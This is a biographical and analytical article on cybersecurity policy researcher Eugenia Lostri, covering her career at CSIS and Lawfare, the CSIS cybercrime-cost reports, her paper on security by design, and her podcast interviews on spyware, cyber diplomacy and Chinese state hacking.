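# Eugenia Lostri: career and work in technology policy at CSIS and Lawfare

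## Education, posts and titles, from Buenos Aires to Lawfare

Eugenia Lostri is a lawyer trained in Argentina who works on cybersecurity policy, which covers the laws, incentives and diplomacy that governments and companies use to prevent and respond to attacks on computer systems. She held two government posts in Argentina, took a master's degree in international law in the United States, and did research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. She then joined Lawfare, a nonprofit publication on national security, law and policy, as a fellow and later became a senior editor. In July 2026, Lawfare listed her as a contributing editor. Few of these steps have public dates, and sources disagree about the most recent ones.

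### Law degrees and government work

According to Lawfare's contributor biography, the main source for her training and early jobs, Lostri holds a law degree from the Universidad Católica Argentina in Buenos Aires. The Org, a website that collects staff lists and organisation charts, lists that degree as equivalent to a J.D., the degree most American lawyers hold. Her second degree is an LLM (Master of Laws) in international law from the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Neither source gives a year for the degrees.

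Both also list two jobs in Argentine government, one in the City of Buenos Aires's undersecretariat for international and institutional relations and the other at the Secretariat for Strategic Affairs, a national body that The Org places within the Argentine presidency. The Org describes the positions as advisory, but there is no public information on whom she advised, on what subjects or for how long. Nothing connects either job with cybersecurity, which first appears in her record with her work at CSIS.

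The city job probably came first, but the evidence is weak and no dates confirm it. The Org lists the city before the Secretariat, though its order may not be chronological, since it also lists her CSIS post of associate fellow before the presumably more junior one of research associate. Lawfare's biography lists the Secretariat before the city, but it runs backwards, from Lawfare to CSIS to Argentina, which would also make the city job the earliest. Where the Fletcher degree fits is also a guess. A law degree, then public service at home, then a master's abroad and a job in Washington would be a common enough path, but no source gives that order.

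### CSIS

CSIS describes itself as a bipartisan, nonprofit policy research organisation. Its researchers write reports and commentary for officials, legislators and companies, and some of the funding comes from companies with a stake in the subject. McAfee, which sells security software, paid for Lewis, Shank and Lostri's *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, a December 2020 report on what cybercrime costs organisations beyond the stolen money.

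Lostri worked in CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, which covers cybersecurity and technology policy, and rose to associate fellow. CSIS has not published a description of her duties. According to its biography of Taylar Rajic, a later associate fellow in the same programme, Rajic's job consists of "research and support" on topics that include cybersecurity and the military use of new technologies in conflict zones. Rajic also publishes commentary under her own name, such as a co-written article of January 2026 on the regulation of stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency). If Lostri's post was similar, she did research, assisted senior colleagues and published under her own name.

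The dates of Lostri's time at CSIS are uncertain. The Org lists her as a research associate and associate fellow there from October 2021 to October 2022, but those dates cannot cover all her work for CSIS, because the McAfee report came out ten months before October 2021. They may cover only the later of the two positions, or they may be wrong. CSIS's page for the report does not settle the dates, since it now labels her "Former Associate Fellow", which must have been written after she left. It is fairly certain that she was doing research for CSIS by late 2020 and had moved to Lawfare by spring 2024 at the latest. A departure in October 2022 would fit this timeline, but The Org is the only source for it.

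### Lawfare and the work of its fellows

The Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Law professors, former officials and policy researchers write much of it, on subjects including surveillance law, the law of armed conflict, sanctions and artificial intelligence. Lawfare also produces several podcasts. On the main one, Lawfare Daily, team members interview policymakers, scholars, journalists and each other, according to Lawfare.

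Lawfare gets money from subscriptions, donations and institutional funders. On the page for *How a Spy in Your Pocket Threatens the End of Privacy*, a podcast interview Lostri conducted about the Pegasus spyware, it invites listeners to pay for a subscription to ad-free episodes or make a one-off donation. Its advertisement for an early-career assistant to its research director listed "funder-required documentation" among the duties.

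A technology fellow at Lawfare is part of the editorial staff and also does research. In *Job Post*, Orpett (2022), Lawfare's executive editor, offered a fellowship of up to two years on cybersecurity and technology policy. The fellow would assess, edit and commission articles, follow developments in the field, and bring in writers from outside the usual circle. The fellow would also do original research on subjects largely of their own choosing. Orpett listed many possible topics, including encryption, election security, data privacy and state hacking operations.

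Applicants for that fellowship had to be admitted to the Koch Associate Program, through its track for "emerging tech policy leaders", before they could apply to Lawfare. No public source shows that Lostri took this route. The May 2022 application deadline fits the period when she joined, but Lawfare may well have had other ways of hiring fellows, and it has not published how or exactly when she joined.

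### From fellow to senior editor

Lostri's first known title at Lawfare was fellow in technology policy and law. Lawfare introduced her that way in the Pegasus interview, which is undated but must be later than July 2021, when the journalists she interviewed published their investigation. She still had the title in May 2024, when she appeared on *The “B- B-Roll” Edition*, an episode of Lawfare's news discussion podcast Rational Security.

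By the end of that year she was a senior editor. Wittes and Orpett (2024), in *The Year That Was*, collected the editorial team's accounts of the past twelve months, and the cybersecurity chapter has the byline "Eugenia Lostri, Senior Editor". Her title therefore changed between May and December 2024. Lawfare also used this title in the episode note for *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary*, but the note is undated and does not narrow the range. Neither source adds a subject area to the title.

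Lostri's biography page at Lawfare is an unreliable guide to when her title changed. A copy stored in November 2025 still listed her as fellow in technology policy and law, almost a year after she had signed the annual review as a senior editor. That title was evidently long out of date, so the July 2024 copy, which also lists her as a fellow, is poor evidence that she was still one that summer.

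No announcement of a promotion has been found, but at least one other Lawfare contributor made a similar move from fellow to senior editor. Kevin Frazier wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence in the 2024 review as a Tarbell Fellow, and by July 2026 Lawfare's *Masthead* listed him as a senior editor. It is less clear how the work changes with the title. Senior editors write articles and host podcasts, but Lostri already hosted podcasts as a fellow, and if her fellowship resembled the one that Orpett advertised, she already edited as well.

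### Contributing editor, and an unconfirmed job at Google

In July 2026 the Lawfare masthead listed Lostri as one of more than sixty contributing editors, most of them professors, practising lawyers or think-tank researchers with a main job elsewhere. She was no longer among the ten senior editors, and she was missing from the staff page, which includes senior editors but not contributing editors. She had probably left the core team while keeping a formal tie to the publication. Not everyone who leaves keeps one. Molly Reynolds and Quinta Jurecic both signed the 2024 review as senior editors, but neither was on the masthead by July 2026.

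A copy of Lawfare's contributor directory stored in October 2026 still had the line "Eugenia Lostri is a Senior Editor at Lawfare", probably because nobody had rewritten the entry, rather than because she had returned to the role over the summer. Some biographies in the directory were current and others were very old. Lawfare had updated the one for Alan Rozenshtein, its research director, to include a new job at the AI company Anthropic. The one for Paul Nelson still had him working at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, although the Trump administration had announced in March 2025 that it would dissolve the agency by the end of that fiscal year. The masthead is more reliable on this point because its purpose is to record who holds which position, while a biography's subject may not have looked at it for years. "Contributing editor" is therefore the best-supported title as of July 2026.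 Lostri stopped being a senior editor sometime after the end of 2024, but the exact date is unknown.

Her current main job is also uncertain. Lawfare lists an employer or a past office for nearly every contributing editor, but not for Lostri. It lists none for Jim Baker or Troy Edwards either, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that she has no other job.

The only lead on Lostri's current main employer is her profile on The Org, which lists her as a senior security analyst at Google since April 2025, with "Government Affairs & Public Policy" in the job title, and gives her location as Washington. The timing is plausible, since a full-time job at a technology company would explain why she went from senior editor to contributing editor. The job would also matter to readers of anything she has published since then on how governments should treat technology companies. But the same profile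 has doubtful CSIS dates, and a copy stored in March 2026 also listed her as a current Lawfare fellow, a title that was out of date by the end of 2024. The Org had not placed her in any company's organisation chart or team. The Google job is possible but unconfirmed by Google, Lawfare or Lostri, so her current main employer is not established.

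## Research on cybercrime and public-private cooperation at CSIS

Lostri's main publications at CSIS are two reports. *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime* (December 2020), written by Lewis and colleagues with funding from McAfee, combines an estimate of worldwide losses with a survey of large organisations. *A Shared Responsibility* (2022) draws on private discussions about how the American government and companies could work together against cyberattacks. Lostri also co-wrote a report on finance and presented a survey about hacking by governments.

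### The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime

The title page lists Zhanna Malekos Smith (Zhanna Shank on CSIS's website) and Lostri as authors and James Lewis as project director. Nothing shows who wrote which part, so the findings can only be attributed to the group. Lostri seems to have had no public role at the launch. CSIS's *Online Event* (2020) lists Lewis, Malekos Smith and an FBI agent, but not her.

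This was CSIS's fourth report on the cost of cybercrime. Its new subject was hidden costs: lost sales, idle systems, staff time, damaged reputation and low morale. Lewis and colleagues thought many organisations did not know they had these costs.

The evidence came from two separate studies. McAfee hired the market research firm Vanson Bourne, which interviewed 1,500 managers online between April and June 2020. Three hundred were in the United States, with 200 each in Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Japan. Some ran IT and others ran different parts of the business, and all worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. CSIS itself estimated worldwide losses, using published figures, interviews with government officials and national income data from the International Monetary Fund.

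In the survey, 92% of respondents named some damage other than financial loss. The largest was lost productivity and working hours. Downtime, when systems do not work at their normal level, had affected 68%. Each organisation's longest outage of 2019 lasted 18 hours on average, and fewer than 1% had an outage longer than seven days. The 18 hours is an average of the longest outages, although one passage of the report presents it as the length of the average interruption. Detecting and responding to an incident took eight people on average, and only 213 of 1,332 organisations managed without outside help.

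The authors relied on cases to describe costs that are harder to count. After hackers released Sony's internal files in 2014, some employees received emails threatening their families, and months later staff still complained of a "leadership vacuum". An employee of Philadelphia's transit authority described morale as "really, really low" after an attack that disrupted bus and rail information for two weeks. These cases show that the damage is real, but the authors give no survey figure for morale that would show how common it is. They also concede that it is hard to assign a dollar value to most hidden costs.

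The survey's figures on planning are less alarming than the executive summary suggests when it says that most organisations had no plans to reduce the effect of incidents on their operations. Of the 1,500 organisations, 951 (63%) had a response plan. Fewer than half (44%) had plans for both prevention and response, but only 1% had neither.

According to the summary, only 32% of the 951 also found their plan "actually effective", which is about 304 organisations, or a fifth of the whole sample. However, those respondents had chosen the answer "completely successful", and another 62% had chosen "somewhat successful", so about 94% thought their plan had worked at least in part. Few managers would call any response to an attack a complete success, which makes the 32% weak evidence that the plans were failing.

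### How far the numbers hold up

The report's best-known estimate is that cybercrime cost the world about $945 billion, or just over 1% of global output. Adding roughly $145 billion in cybersecurity spending brought the total to about $1.09 trillion, which the report called a "$1 trillion dollar drag on the global economy".

CSIS calculated the $945 billion figure with a model from its earlier reports, not from the survey. The model adjusts for national income, presumably so that CSIS can use figures from countries with good data to estimate losses in countries without them. The report contains no equations, no list of the countries with usable data and no margin of error, so outsiders cannot rerun the calculation or tell how much the total would change if, say, losses in poorer countries did not track income.

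The estimate of losses also depends heavily on how CSIS valued stolen intellectual property. The report attributes two thirds of monetary losses to intellectual property theft and financial crime together, without splitting the two. It acknowledges that a theft need not cause a direct loss if the thief cannot use what was stolen. By contrast, a competent rival that copies a design may take its owner's market. The report also quotes an estimate that Chinese economic espionage has done "half a trillion to a trillion dollars" of damage to the American economy, without stating the period covered. If that were an annual figure, it would account for more than half of the worldwide total.

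The estimate adds the entire security market to losses. Including security spending is reasonable in principle, since money spent on guards is part of the cost of theft, but some of that spending would continue even in a much safer world.

The growth rate is uncertain too. Lewis's 2018 predecessor report, *Economic Impact of Cybercrime*, put annual losses at close to $600 billion, up from about $445 billion in a 2014 study. The 2020 report repeats the $600 billion figure in its text, but its chart has different figures for both earlier years.

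| Year of estimate | Figure in CSIS's text | Figure in the 2020 chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about $445 billion | $475 billion |
| 2018 | about $600 billion | $522.5 billion |
| 2020 | about $945 billion | $945 billion |
| Growth from 2018 to 2020 | about 58% | about 81% |

The chart's figure of $522.5 billion is exactly halfway between $445 billion and $600 billion, and its title refers to an "average cost". The chart may therefore compare the midpoint of a range for 2018 with a single estimate for 2020, which would exaggerate the rise. The text describes the increase only as "more than 50%", which fits the lower rate. Lewis and colleagues attribute part of the increase to better reporting by countries and companies, but do not estimate how much.

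The survey figures are inconsistent. In the executive summary, only 4% of respondents claimed to have had no incident in 2019, which implies that up to 96% had one. A later passage gives the share as two thirds, and elsewhere the report uses a base of 1,332 organisations with incidents, or 89%. Neither the appendices nor the note on method reconciles these figures. "Two thirds" is probably a mistaken reference to the 68% that had downtime, and respondents who did not know whether they had had an incident could account for the gap between 89% and 96%.

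The meaning of a $590,000 figure is less clear. The authors first give it as the average cost of downtime to a single department, but when they compare it with insurance payouts, they call it the average cost of a cyberattack. They also report an average of $762,231 for an organisation's longest outage, which is less than the $965,000 they give for engineering departments alone. These averages may come from different groups of respondents, but the report does not provide the breakdown. The captions of two charts are also swapped, so careless editing may account for some of the confusion.

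The survey is a limited guide to cybercrime worldwide because it covered only seven rich countries and no organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff. Its results also depend on what managers knew, and 18% of those outside IT could not say how many security investigations their organisation had carried out.

McAfee had a commercial interest in the results, because a large, fast-growing loss figure and poorly prepared customers help sell security software. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and parts of the report are awkward for a software company. Lack of user knowledge had helped attackers succeed at 38% of the organisations with incidents, yet the most common reaction, at 45%, was to buy new or different security software, which the authors called understandable but insufficient. They also warned that large organisations already used an average of 47 security tools from 10 vendors, and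 that staff lost time making them work together, though a big vendor could use this warning to sell an integrated package. McAfee's interest is a reason to be cautious more about the headline total, which outsiders can't check, than about the advice, which is conventional.

### Criminals, states and artificial intelligence

Lewis and colleagues name criminals' use of artificial intelligence and "deep fakes" (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) as one reason for the increase in cybercrime, but they offer little evidence for this. In a short appendix, they describe schemes using synthetic media as becoming more common and list extortion, blackmail and romance fraud as possible uses of face-swapping technology. They include no survey question, loss figure or worked case on the subject. In 2020 this was a reasonable warning about the future, but it could not support a claim about why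 losses had already risen.

Another appendix covers criminals and the governments that shelter or employ them. The authors argue that Russia tolerates skilled criminals in return for occasional service to the state, while North Korea steals to fund itself, with up to $2 billion possibly going to weapons research. A case study from Duke University supports this account less well. The university and its partners run decoy systems that record attempted intrusions. From January to July 2020, these systems logged an average of 33,292 connections a day from China, 17,619 from Russia, 2,656 from Iran and five from North Korea, yet the heading groups all four countries as attackers of American universities. Network addresses also show where a machine is but not who controls it, and the authors note that attackers use American infrastructure to hide their origin.

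The comparatively modest recommendations are basic security measures applied everywhere, common requirements, staff training, openness within the organisation, and plans for prevention and response. The authors observed that most victims of supposedly sophisticated attacks had struggled with common weaknesses. A central question of the 2022 report was why organisations neglect precautions they already know about.

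### A Shared Responsibility

Lostri wrote CSIS's 2022 report with Lewis, by then director of the Strategic Technologies Program, and Georgia Wood, a research assistant. She is listed first, and SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, called her the primary author. The computer company HP Inc. supported the work.

CSIS held two private roundtables with senior government officials and heads of information security from large companies in several American industries to find common problems, compare practices and identify ways to cooperate. According to SC Media, the meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule encourages frankness, particularly from executives whose companies have been hacked, but it also means that readers cannot tell whether a remark came from a regulator or a company. The report does not name the companies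 or give the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how many people "participants agreed" refers to.

Its summary often includes participants' remarks, in quotation marks, in the same paragraph as the authors' advice. One participant said that "basic mistakes are being exploited", and another complained that "the market has not driven security". The authors made the detailed recommendations themselves, building on the discussions and adding their own examples and research.

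Four of the nine recommendations are meant to raise the minimum level of security. The authors wanted an agreed standard of care across industries, part of it mandatory, covering measures such as installing software updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login. They noted that voluntary standards can already have legal force in practice, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, examines whether a company followed the procedures in a voluntary federal framework when bringing a case against it.

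They proposed helping small and medium-sized firms, which often lack both money and specialists, with tailored government resources, official lists of trusted suppliers and better loan terms for those that meet a minimum standard. They also advised organisations to protect their most valuable systems, the "crown jewels", first and accept some weakness elsewhere. A company that patches a long list of flaws in no particular order can leave its most important system exposed for months.

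They proposed using government purchasing to create more demand for security. They put the federal cybersecurity market at between $14.4 billion and $20 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. If agencies bought only products that met higher standards, suppliers would have a reason to improve what they sold to everyone. The proposal addressed participants' complaint that companies had little reason to make strong login security the default when few customers asked for it.

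The advice to support victims before punishing them rests on more mixed evidence. Executives described the government as adversarial at times, and one recalled receiving an FTC order listing the company's faults while it was moving staff to remote work during the pandemic. The authors suggested a response service modelled on the federal disaster agency to send people, money and tools after an attack. Their main example of successful cooperation was the response to a flaw found in late 2021 in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. Agencies and companies quickly shared guidance and detection tools. But the FTC also threatened legal action against companies that failed to fix the flaw, so the example cannot show that help alone would have been enough. The authors did not claim that it would. They called purely voluntary action insufficient and reported that participants were more open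 to mandatory rules than in earlier discussions, provided the rules were not punitive.

To address the shortage of skilled staff, they proposed a cyber version of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme. The government would pay for a four-year degree in return for five years of service. They saw a risk that companies able to rely on publicly funded specialists might spend less on their own defences.

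They were cautious about insurance. In theory, insurers can reward good security with lower premiums, but the authors found that this had not yet worked. After the destructive malware NotPetya spread worldwide in 2017, insurers refused to cover an estimated $1.4 billion in damage to the drug company Merck because they regarded the attack as an act of war. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. By then, the London insurance market had drafted new exclusions for state cyber operations.

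In the last two recommendations, the authors urged officials and companies to work on threats together, rather than just exchange warnings, and called for closer cooperation with allies on arrests and emergency response. Participants spoke well of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a Department of Homeland Security body in which agencies and companies plan and share information. It was less than a year old, and the argument for expanding it rested largely on the example of the Log4j software vulnerability. The authors also advised starting any wider programme with mature companies and limiting the number of members. That is sensible for a working group handling sensitive information, but it leaves small firms dependent on what larger ones pass on.

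Small firms were also absent from the discussion. CSIS had invited executives from "major enterprises", so the participants who said "we have to pull the smaller companies up" were talking about companies other than their own. The proposals may still be good, but nobody had tested them on the small firms they were meant for.

Lostri's comments to SC Media mostly relay what she had heard at the meetings rather than her own views. She said that participants had described the Collaborative as "definitely a positive development signifying change" and recognised how well the federal government had communicated with companies. She also described a lot of talk about small and medium-sized firms being left out, and about incentives and resources that could come from bigger companies as well as the government. Her own position is easier to find in the report, though she shares it with two co-authors.

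### Other CSIS work

Lostri also presented the findings of a survey on government-backed hacking, which Trellix released in March 2022 as *In the Crosshairs*. Vanson Bourne, which also did the fieldwork for the McAfee project, interviewed 800 IT security managers in seven countries in late 2021. As with that project, a security company had a stake in the subject. According to Trellix (2022), CSIS wrote the report. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2022) named Lostri and John Fokker, Trellix's head of cyber investigations, as presenters of the results on 28 March. She probably contributed to the text, but the event page does not list her as an author.

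The survey is more useful as a record of what security managers believed than as a count of attacks. Eighty-six percent thought it at least somewhat likely that a criminal group acting for a government had targeted them. Only 27% were completely confident that their organisation could tell a state-backed attack from any other. Trellix's press release changed the meaning of one result. In the report, more than 90% said they had shared information about attacks, but the press release described them as willing to share it publicly.

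The introduction repeats the $1 trillion figure from 2020 as what cybercrime "costs the world", but omits the earlier explanation that CSIS reached this total by adding security spending to its estimate of losses.

A month later, on 25 April 2022, CSIS published *Strategic Competition in the Financial Gray Zone*, which CSIS's *Technology and Innovation* page credits to Lewis, Lostri, Donatienne Ruy and Heather Conley. In security policy, "gray zone" commonly refers to hostile acts by states that stop short of war. Judging by the title, Lostri's work on the report went beyond computer security to the use of finance in rivalry between states.

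## Articles, editing and podcast interviews at Lawfare

At Lawfare, Lostri shifted her focus from organisations that neglect basic precautions to the companies that sell them insecure software. Her most substantial signed piece there is a research paper on secure software design, which she wrote with Justin Sherman, a Lawfare contributing editor who runs the consultancy Global Cyber Strategies. Most of her other known work for Lawfare is podcast interviews.

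### What companies mean by "security by design"

"Security by design" means planning for security while a product is being developed, instead of adding it after the product is on sale. The idea became prominent in March 2023, when the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed moving responsibility for security from users to software makers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then promoted it to companies. In *“Security by Design” in Practice*, Lostri and Sherman (2024) asked whether industry and government meant the same thing by this term and by its companion, "security by default". They thought the answers could matter in court because future laws on software liability might use these terms.

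They started with a literature review, which they and Reganne Hardy had published in February 2024 as an annotated list of resources. Lawfare called the list a "point-in-time effort" to collect government documents, corporate practice and analysis. Much of the thinking is old. In 1975, computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles, including that each program should run with the fewest privileges it needs.

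The new evidence came from interviews held before May 2024 with experts at Google, Microsoft, CISA, the security company CrowdStrike, the industrial technology company Schneider Electric and an open-source software organisation that asked not to be named. Apple declined to take part.

Most interviewees agreed that security by design is a set of processes, not a particular technology, and that it includes a company's internal rules as well as its code. Several companies, for example, make their developers use "memory-safe" programming languages, which prevent a common class of errors in how programs handle memory. The approved language appears by default when a developer opens the programming tool, and developers need permission to use a different one. Lostri and Sherman thought that making the safe choice the easy one could spread security through a company with thousands of developers. Web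 page templates with built-in protections work the same way.

The experts agreed less on what to do in practice. Google's experts described "fuzzing", which means feeding a program random or faulty data to see whether it fails. Microsoft's experts cited the company's development framework and customers' requirements, such as the rules for payment or health data. CrowdStrike's experts wanted more attention to attackers who log in with genuine credentials.

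The interviewees from Google and CISA also disagreed about small companies. Google's stressed that secure infrastructure is expensive and that most companies cannot afford to build it, while CISA's said small firms could make plenty of cheap improvements. Both positions suit the people who hold them, since high costs favour companies that have already paid them and CISA was trying to get everyone to start. But Google's experts also said the biggest companies should carry most of the burden, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

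The sample is small, at six organisations, and includes no startups or small software vendors. The finding of "relative consensus" therefore applies to organisations that already take security seriously, and is weak evidence about the less mature companies that some interviewees considered the main problem. The paper also does not give the number of people interviewed. Lawfare, the publisher, disclosed in an editor's note to a paper by Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig (2025) that Google supports it financially, and said that it had handled that paper independently. The note does not give a start date for the funding.

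In April 2023, CISA defined products as secure by design if their makers built them to give reasonable protection against attackers, and as secure by default if they resisted common attacks "out of the box without additional charge". The paper's interviewees outside CISA saw little difference between the two. Lostri and Sherman agreed, and suggested that "security by design" alone was probably the clearest term for agencies and companies to use.

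However, CISA's definition mentions price, which is a good reason to keep both terms. A vendor can design an excellent security feature and then charge extra for it, leaving customers who don't pay without it. Lostri and Sherman do not discuss price when they compare the terms, perhaps because they mistakenly paraphrase "without additional charge" as "without additional change". A related argument is that "default" refers to the settings a user first sees. Sherman replied that choosing safe settings is part of design, which is reasonable for settings but does not address price.

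### Lostri's views on liability and the software market

Pell, Lostri and colleagues (2024) discussed the paper on Lawfare Daily on 19 August 2024, in the episode *Eugenia Lostri and Justin Sherman on Security by Design in Practice*. Sherman, Lostri's co-author, wanted to "ditch this default concept". Lostri also thought that "secure by default" added little, but she could see a distinction if "design" ended before the product reached the customer. She pointed out that Microsoft, whose experts had been sceptical of the term, had since made it one of three principles of a new security programme, and that the phrase was coming into common use whether or not it was useful.

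Lostri regarded security by design and legal liability as complementary. She said that following the design principles would help create "at least a positive presumption against software liability". A company sued over a flaw would presumably have a stronger defense if it could show it had followed them. That would give companies a reason to adopt principles that CISA, which is not a regulator, can only recommend.

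A court would need to be able to tell whether a company had complied, but Lostri and Sherman left open whether the principles were precise enough to become enforceable standards. Jim Dempsey of Stanford had proposed one answer in an earlier paper for Lawfare. Its title, quoted in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), indicates that he would judge the product when deciding liability and the development process when deciding whether a company deserves protection from liability.

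She did not expect the market to solve the problem. Buyers rarely demand security, she argued, and a company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to a rival. Companies face few legal consequences for unsafe products, and engineers are not trained to think about security. She also acknowledged that security can inconvenience users, such as people who roll their eyes at having to enter yet another login code, and that a product can become so secure that nobody wants it.

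Her main example was a breach of Microsoft's email service in May and June 2023. Hackers thought to be working for China obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to issue themselves valid login credentials. Combined with another flaw, the key gave them access to essentially any account on the service. They read the mail of hundreds of people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, blamed a series of avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security a low priority. Microsoft disputed the criticism of its culture, but its chief executive told employees to put security ahead of other goals, and its president told Congress that the company was changing how it assessed and rewarded staff. Lostri thought these changes showed that "there was room for improvement". They also fit her argument about the market,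 since they followed a government investigation rather than a loss of customers.

Lostri called for better education of lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, but did not propose a specific law. She endorsed Sherman's closing remarks, which included a call to keep discussing mandatory requirements. Her stance is close to the 2022 CSIS report's position on voluntary action.

Market pressure only makes software more secure if customers reward secure products, and the people Lostri and Sherman interviewed said that demand for such products was limited. Those who distrust regulation would nevertheless leave software security to customers. According to a Lawfare article written after Trump returned to office, this has been the Republican instinct since Reagan, and one would normally assume that Biden's proposal for software liability was dead.

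Another contribution to the same project raises a more awkward objection. According to the summary on Lawfare's *Security by Design* page, the evidence suggests that guiding small businesses towards secure configurations matters more than eliminating vulnerabilities. If so, better settings would help those customers more than better code, which is another argument for keeping the word "default".

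### The Security by Design project and her editorial work

The paper was part of a project that Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor in chief, and Paul Rosenzweig announced in August 2023. It examined how law and policy could get developers to build safer software. By June 2025, the project had produced 19 papers and articles and three podcasts, according to Ghaffari-Tabrizi and colleagues. They drew lessons from it that September in *Security by Design in Perspective* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025).

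Lostri and Sherman wrote their paper to frame the project. Lostri told Stephanie Pell, a Lawfare senior editor, that "we at Lawfare" had started it, but no source names her as its director or editor. She is not listed as an author on either of the closing papers, and Pell hosted the episode with Dempsey.

Given her titles, she very likely commissioned and edited articles, but her short Lawfare biography lists no duties, and Lawfare has not published a list of the articles she handled. Her work as a podcast host is much better documented.

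### Interviews on spyware and cyber diplomacy

Lostri's earliest known dated work at Lawfare is an interview about Pegasus, which Lawfare published on 17 January 2023. Her guests were Laurent Richard, founder of the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories, and Sandrine Rigaud, its editor-in-chief. Together with Amnesty International's Security Lab, they had led an investigation by 17 media organisations. In July 2021 it exposed how some governments regularly used Pegasus, spyware that secretly takes data from phones, against journalists, human rights activists and political dissidents. Richard and Rigaud had just written a book about the investigation. They and Lostri discussed how the team had kept its own communications secure, how so many newsrooms had worked together, and what the investigation had changed.

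Two months later she returned to spyware in *Biden’s Executive Order on Commercial Spyware* (Patja, Lostri and DeSombre Bernsen, 2023), which discussed an order President Biden had issued four days earlier. The order restricts American agencies from using commercial spyware if they determine that it poses a security or counterintelligence risk to the United States, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. It is not a complete ban, and it does not cover sales to other governments. Lostri and Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, also discussed how spyware companies might adapt and what remained to be done.

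Lawfare wrote in its summary that they discussed why the order was "a welcomed development", but did not say which of them held that opinion. It published summaries of both spyware episodes without transcripts, so there is no written record of Lostri's position on spyware.

Her interviews on diplomacy followed United Nations negotiations over a cybercrime treaty. In August 2023, while delegates were meeting in New York, Lostri, Jaarsma and Patja (2023) asked in *Unpacking Cyber Diplomacy with Ambassador Nathalie Jaarsma* whether countries had enough common ground to reach consensus. The delegates finished a text a year later. In September 2024, Lostri, Ashton-Hart and Patja (2024) discussed criticism of the treaty in *Nick Ashton-Hart on the UN Cybercrime Convention*. Russia had proposed the treaty as a way to coordinate the fight against cross-border crime, but human rights advocates, civil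 society groups and industry had all objected.

More than 72 UN members had signed the treaty by October 2025, according to *Former cyber diplomat Lewis pushes back on stakeholder concerns* (Beard, 2025). James Lewis, Lostri's former co-author at CSIS, argued that the treaty's human rights protections addressed critics' concerns and that the United States should ratify it. Lostri's view of the treaty is not known.

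### Can the United States deter Volt Typhoon?

On 5 November 2024, Lawfare published Lostri's interview with Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne. She was a senior editor by then, though Lawfare had called her a fellow in the September treaty episode. They discussed Cary's article on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that breaks into American critical infrastructure such as water systems. Cary linked the group to the Chinese military and argued that it was gaining access to systems with no intelligence value so that China's leaders could disrupt them in a future crisis.

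Cary did not think the United States could deter these intrusions. One way to deter an attacker is denial, which means defending so well that attacks are not worth attempting. But many targets are small local utilities, and the military units they face have tens of thousands of staff. He did not think denial could work for these utilities within a decade, though he was more optimistic about military bases, which have money for backup systems.

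The other way is punishment. Cary thought that public accusations and indictments had failed, and cited leaked chats in which employees of iSoon, a Chinese hacking contractor, boasted about American indictments. He therefore wanted the United States to focus on deterring China from using its access. That requires knowing when China would use it, because threats that might work before a war differ greatly from those available once fighting has begun. Cary did not claim to know when that would be. This is the weak point of his advice, since American officials would have to predict a decision that Chinese leaders may not yet have made.

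Lostri pressed Cary most on "naming and shaming", the practice of publicly identifying the people or governments behind an attack, which she said particularly interested her. She added, drawing on the scholar Thomas Rid, that reporting that treats hackers as formidable can give them more credibility and make them harder to counter. Cary agreed, and said that analysts sometimes credit hackers with patience when the hackers may only be waiting for paperwork.

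She then challenged his argument by asking why China publishes reports denying responsibility and blaming the United States if public accusations have no effect. Cary replied that the Chinese Communist Party does care about world opinion. It had stepped up these reports after the United States, the European Union and Britain jointly condemned an earlier Chinese operation, and it had issued the latest one in five languages. Public accusations may therefore have a diplomatic effect even if they do not stop the hackers. When Lostri asked whether other countries believed the Chinese reports, Cary said someone would have to study that.

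Near the end, she asked whether better defences would need regulation or whether to wait for "all these voluntary commitments and nice words" to work. Cary answered from experience that in some companies only regulation had persuaded executives to give security teams more money. Her phrasing suggests impatience with voluntary measures, but she was asking a question, and her August interview is better evidence of her views.

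Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, has similarly said that intrusions of this kind looked like preparation for sabotage that could cut off power or water and slow American mobilisation in a crisis. Stanford FSI, an international affairs institute, quoted her remarks.

### Salt Typhoon and the encryption debate

Lostri also followed Salt Typhoon, a different Chinese group, which broke into American telecommunications companies. She first discussed the breach on Lawfare's Rational Security podcast on 17 October 2024, with Scott Anderson, Benjamin Wittes and Anastasiia Lapatina, Lawfare's Ukraine fellow. The episode, *A Rabbi, the Pope, and an Argentinian Lawyer Walk Into a Bar* (Anderson, Wittes and colleagues, 2024), covered what the breach meant for the American surveillance system, the fighting in Russia's Kursk region and Israel's expected response to an Iranian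 missile attack.

For decades, the FBI had complained that encryption was making it "go dark", meaning that investigators with a valid warrant could not read what they were entitled to see. But after the Salt Typhoon breach, FBI and CISA officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps. On 18 December, Lostri moderated *Susan Landau and Alan Rozenshtein Debate End-to-End Encryption (Again!)* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), which examined this change.

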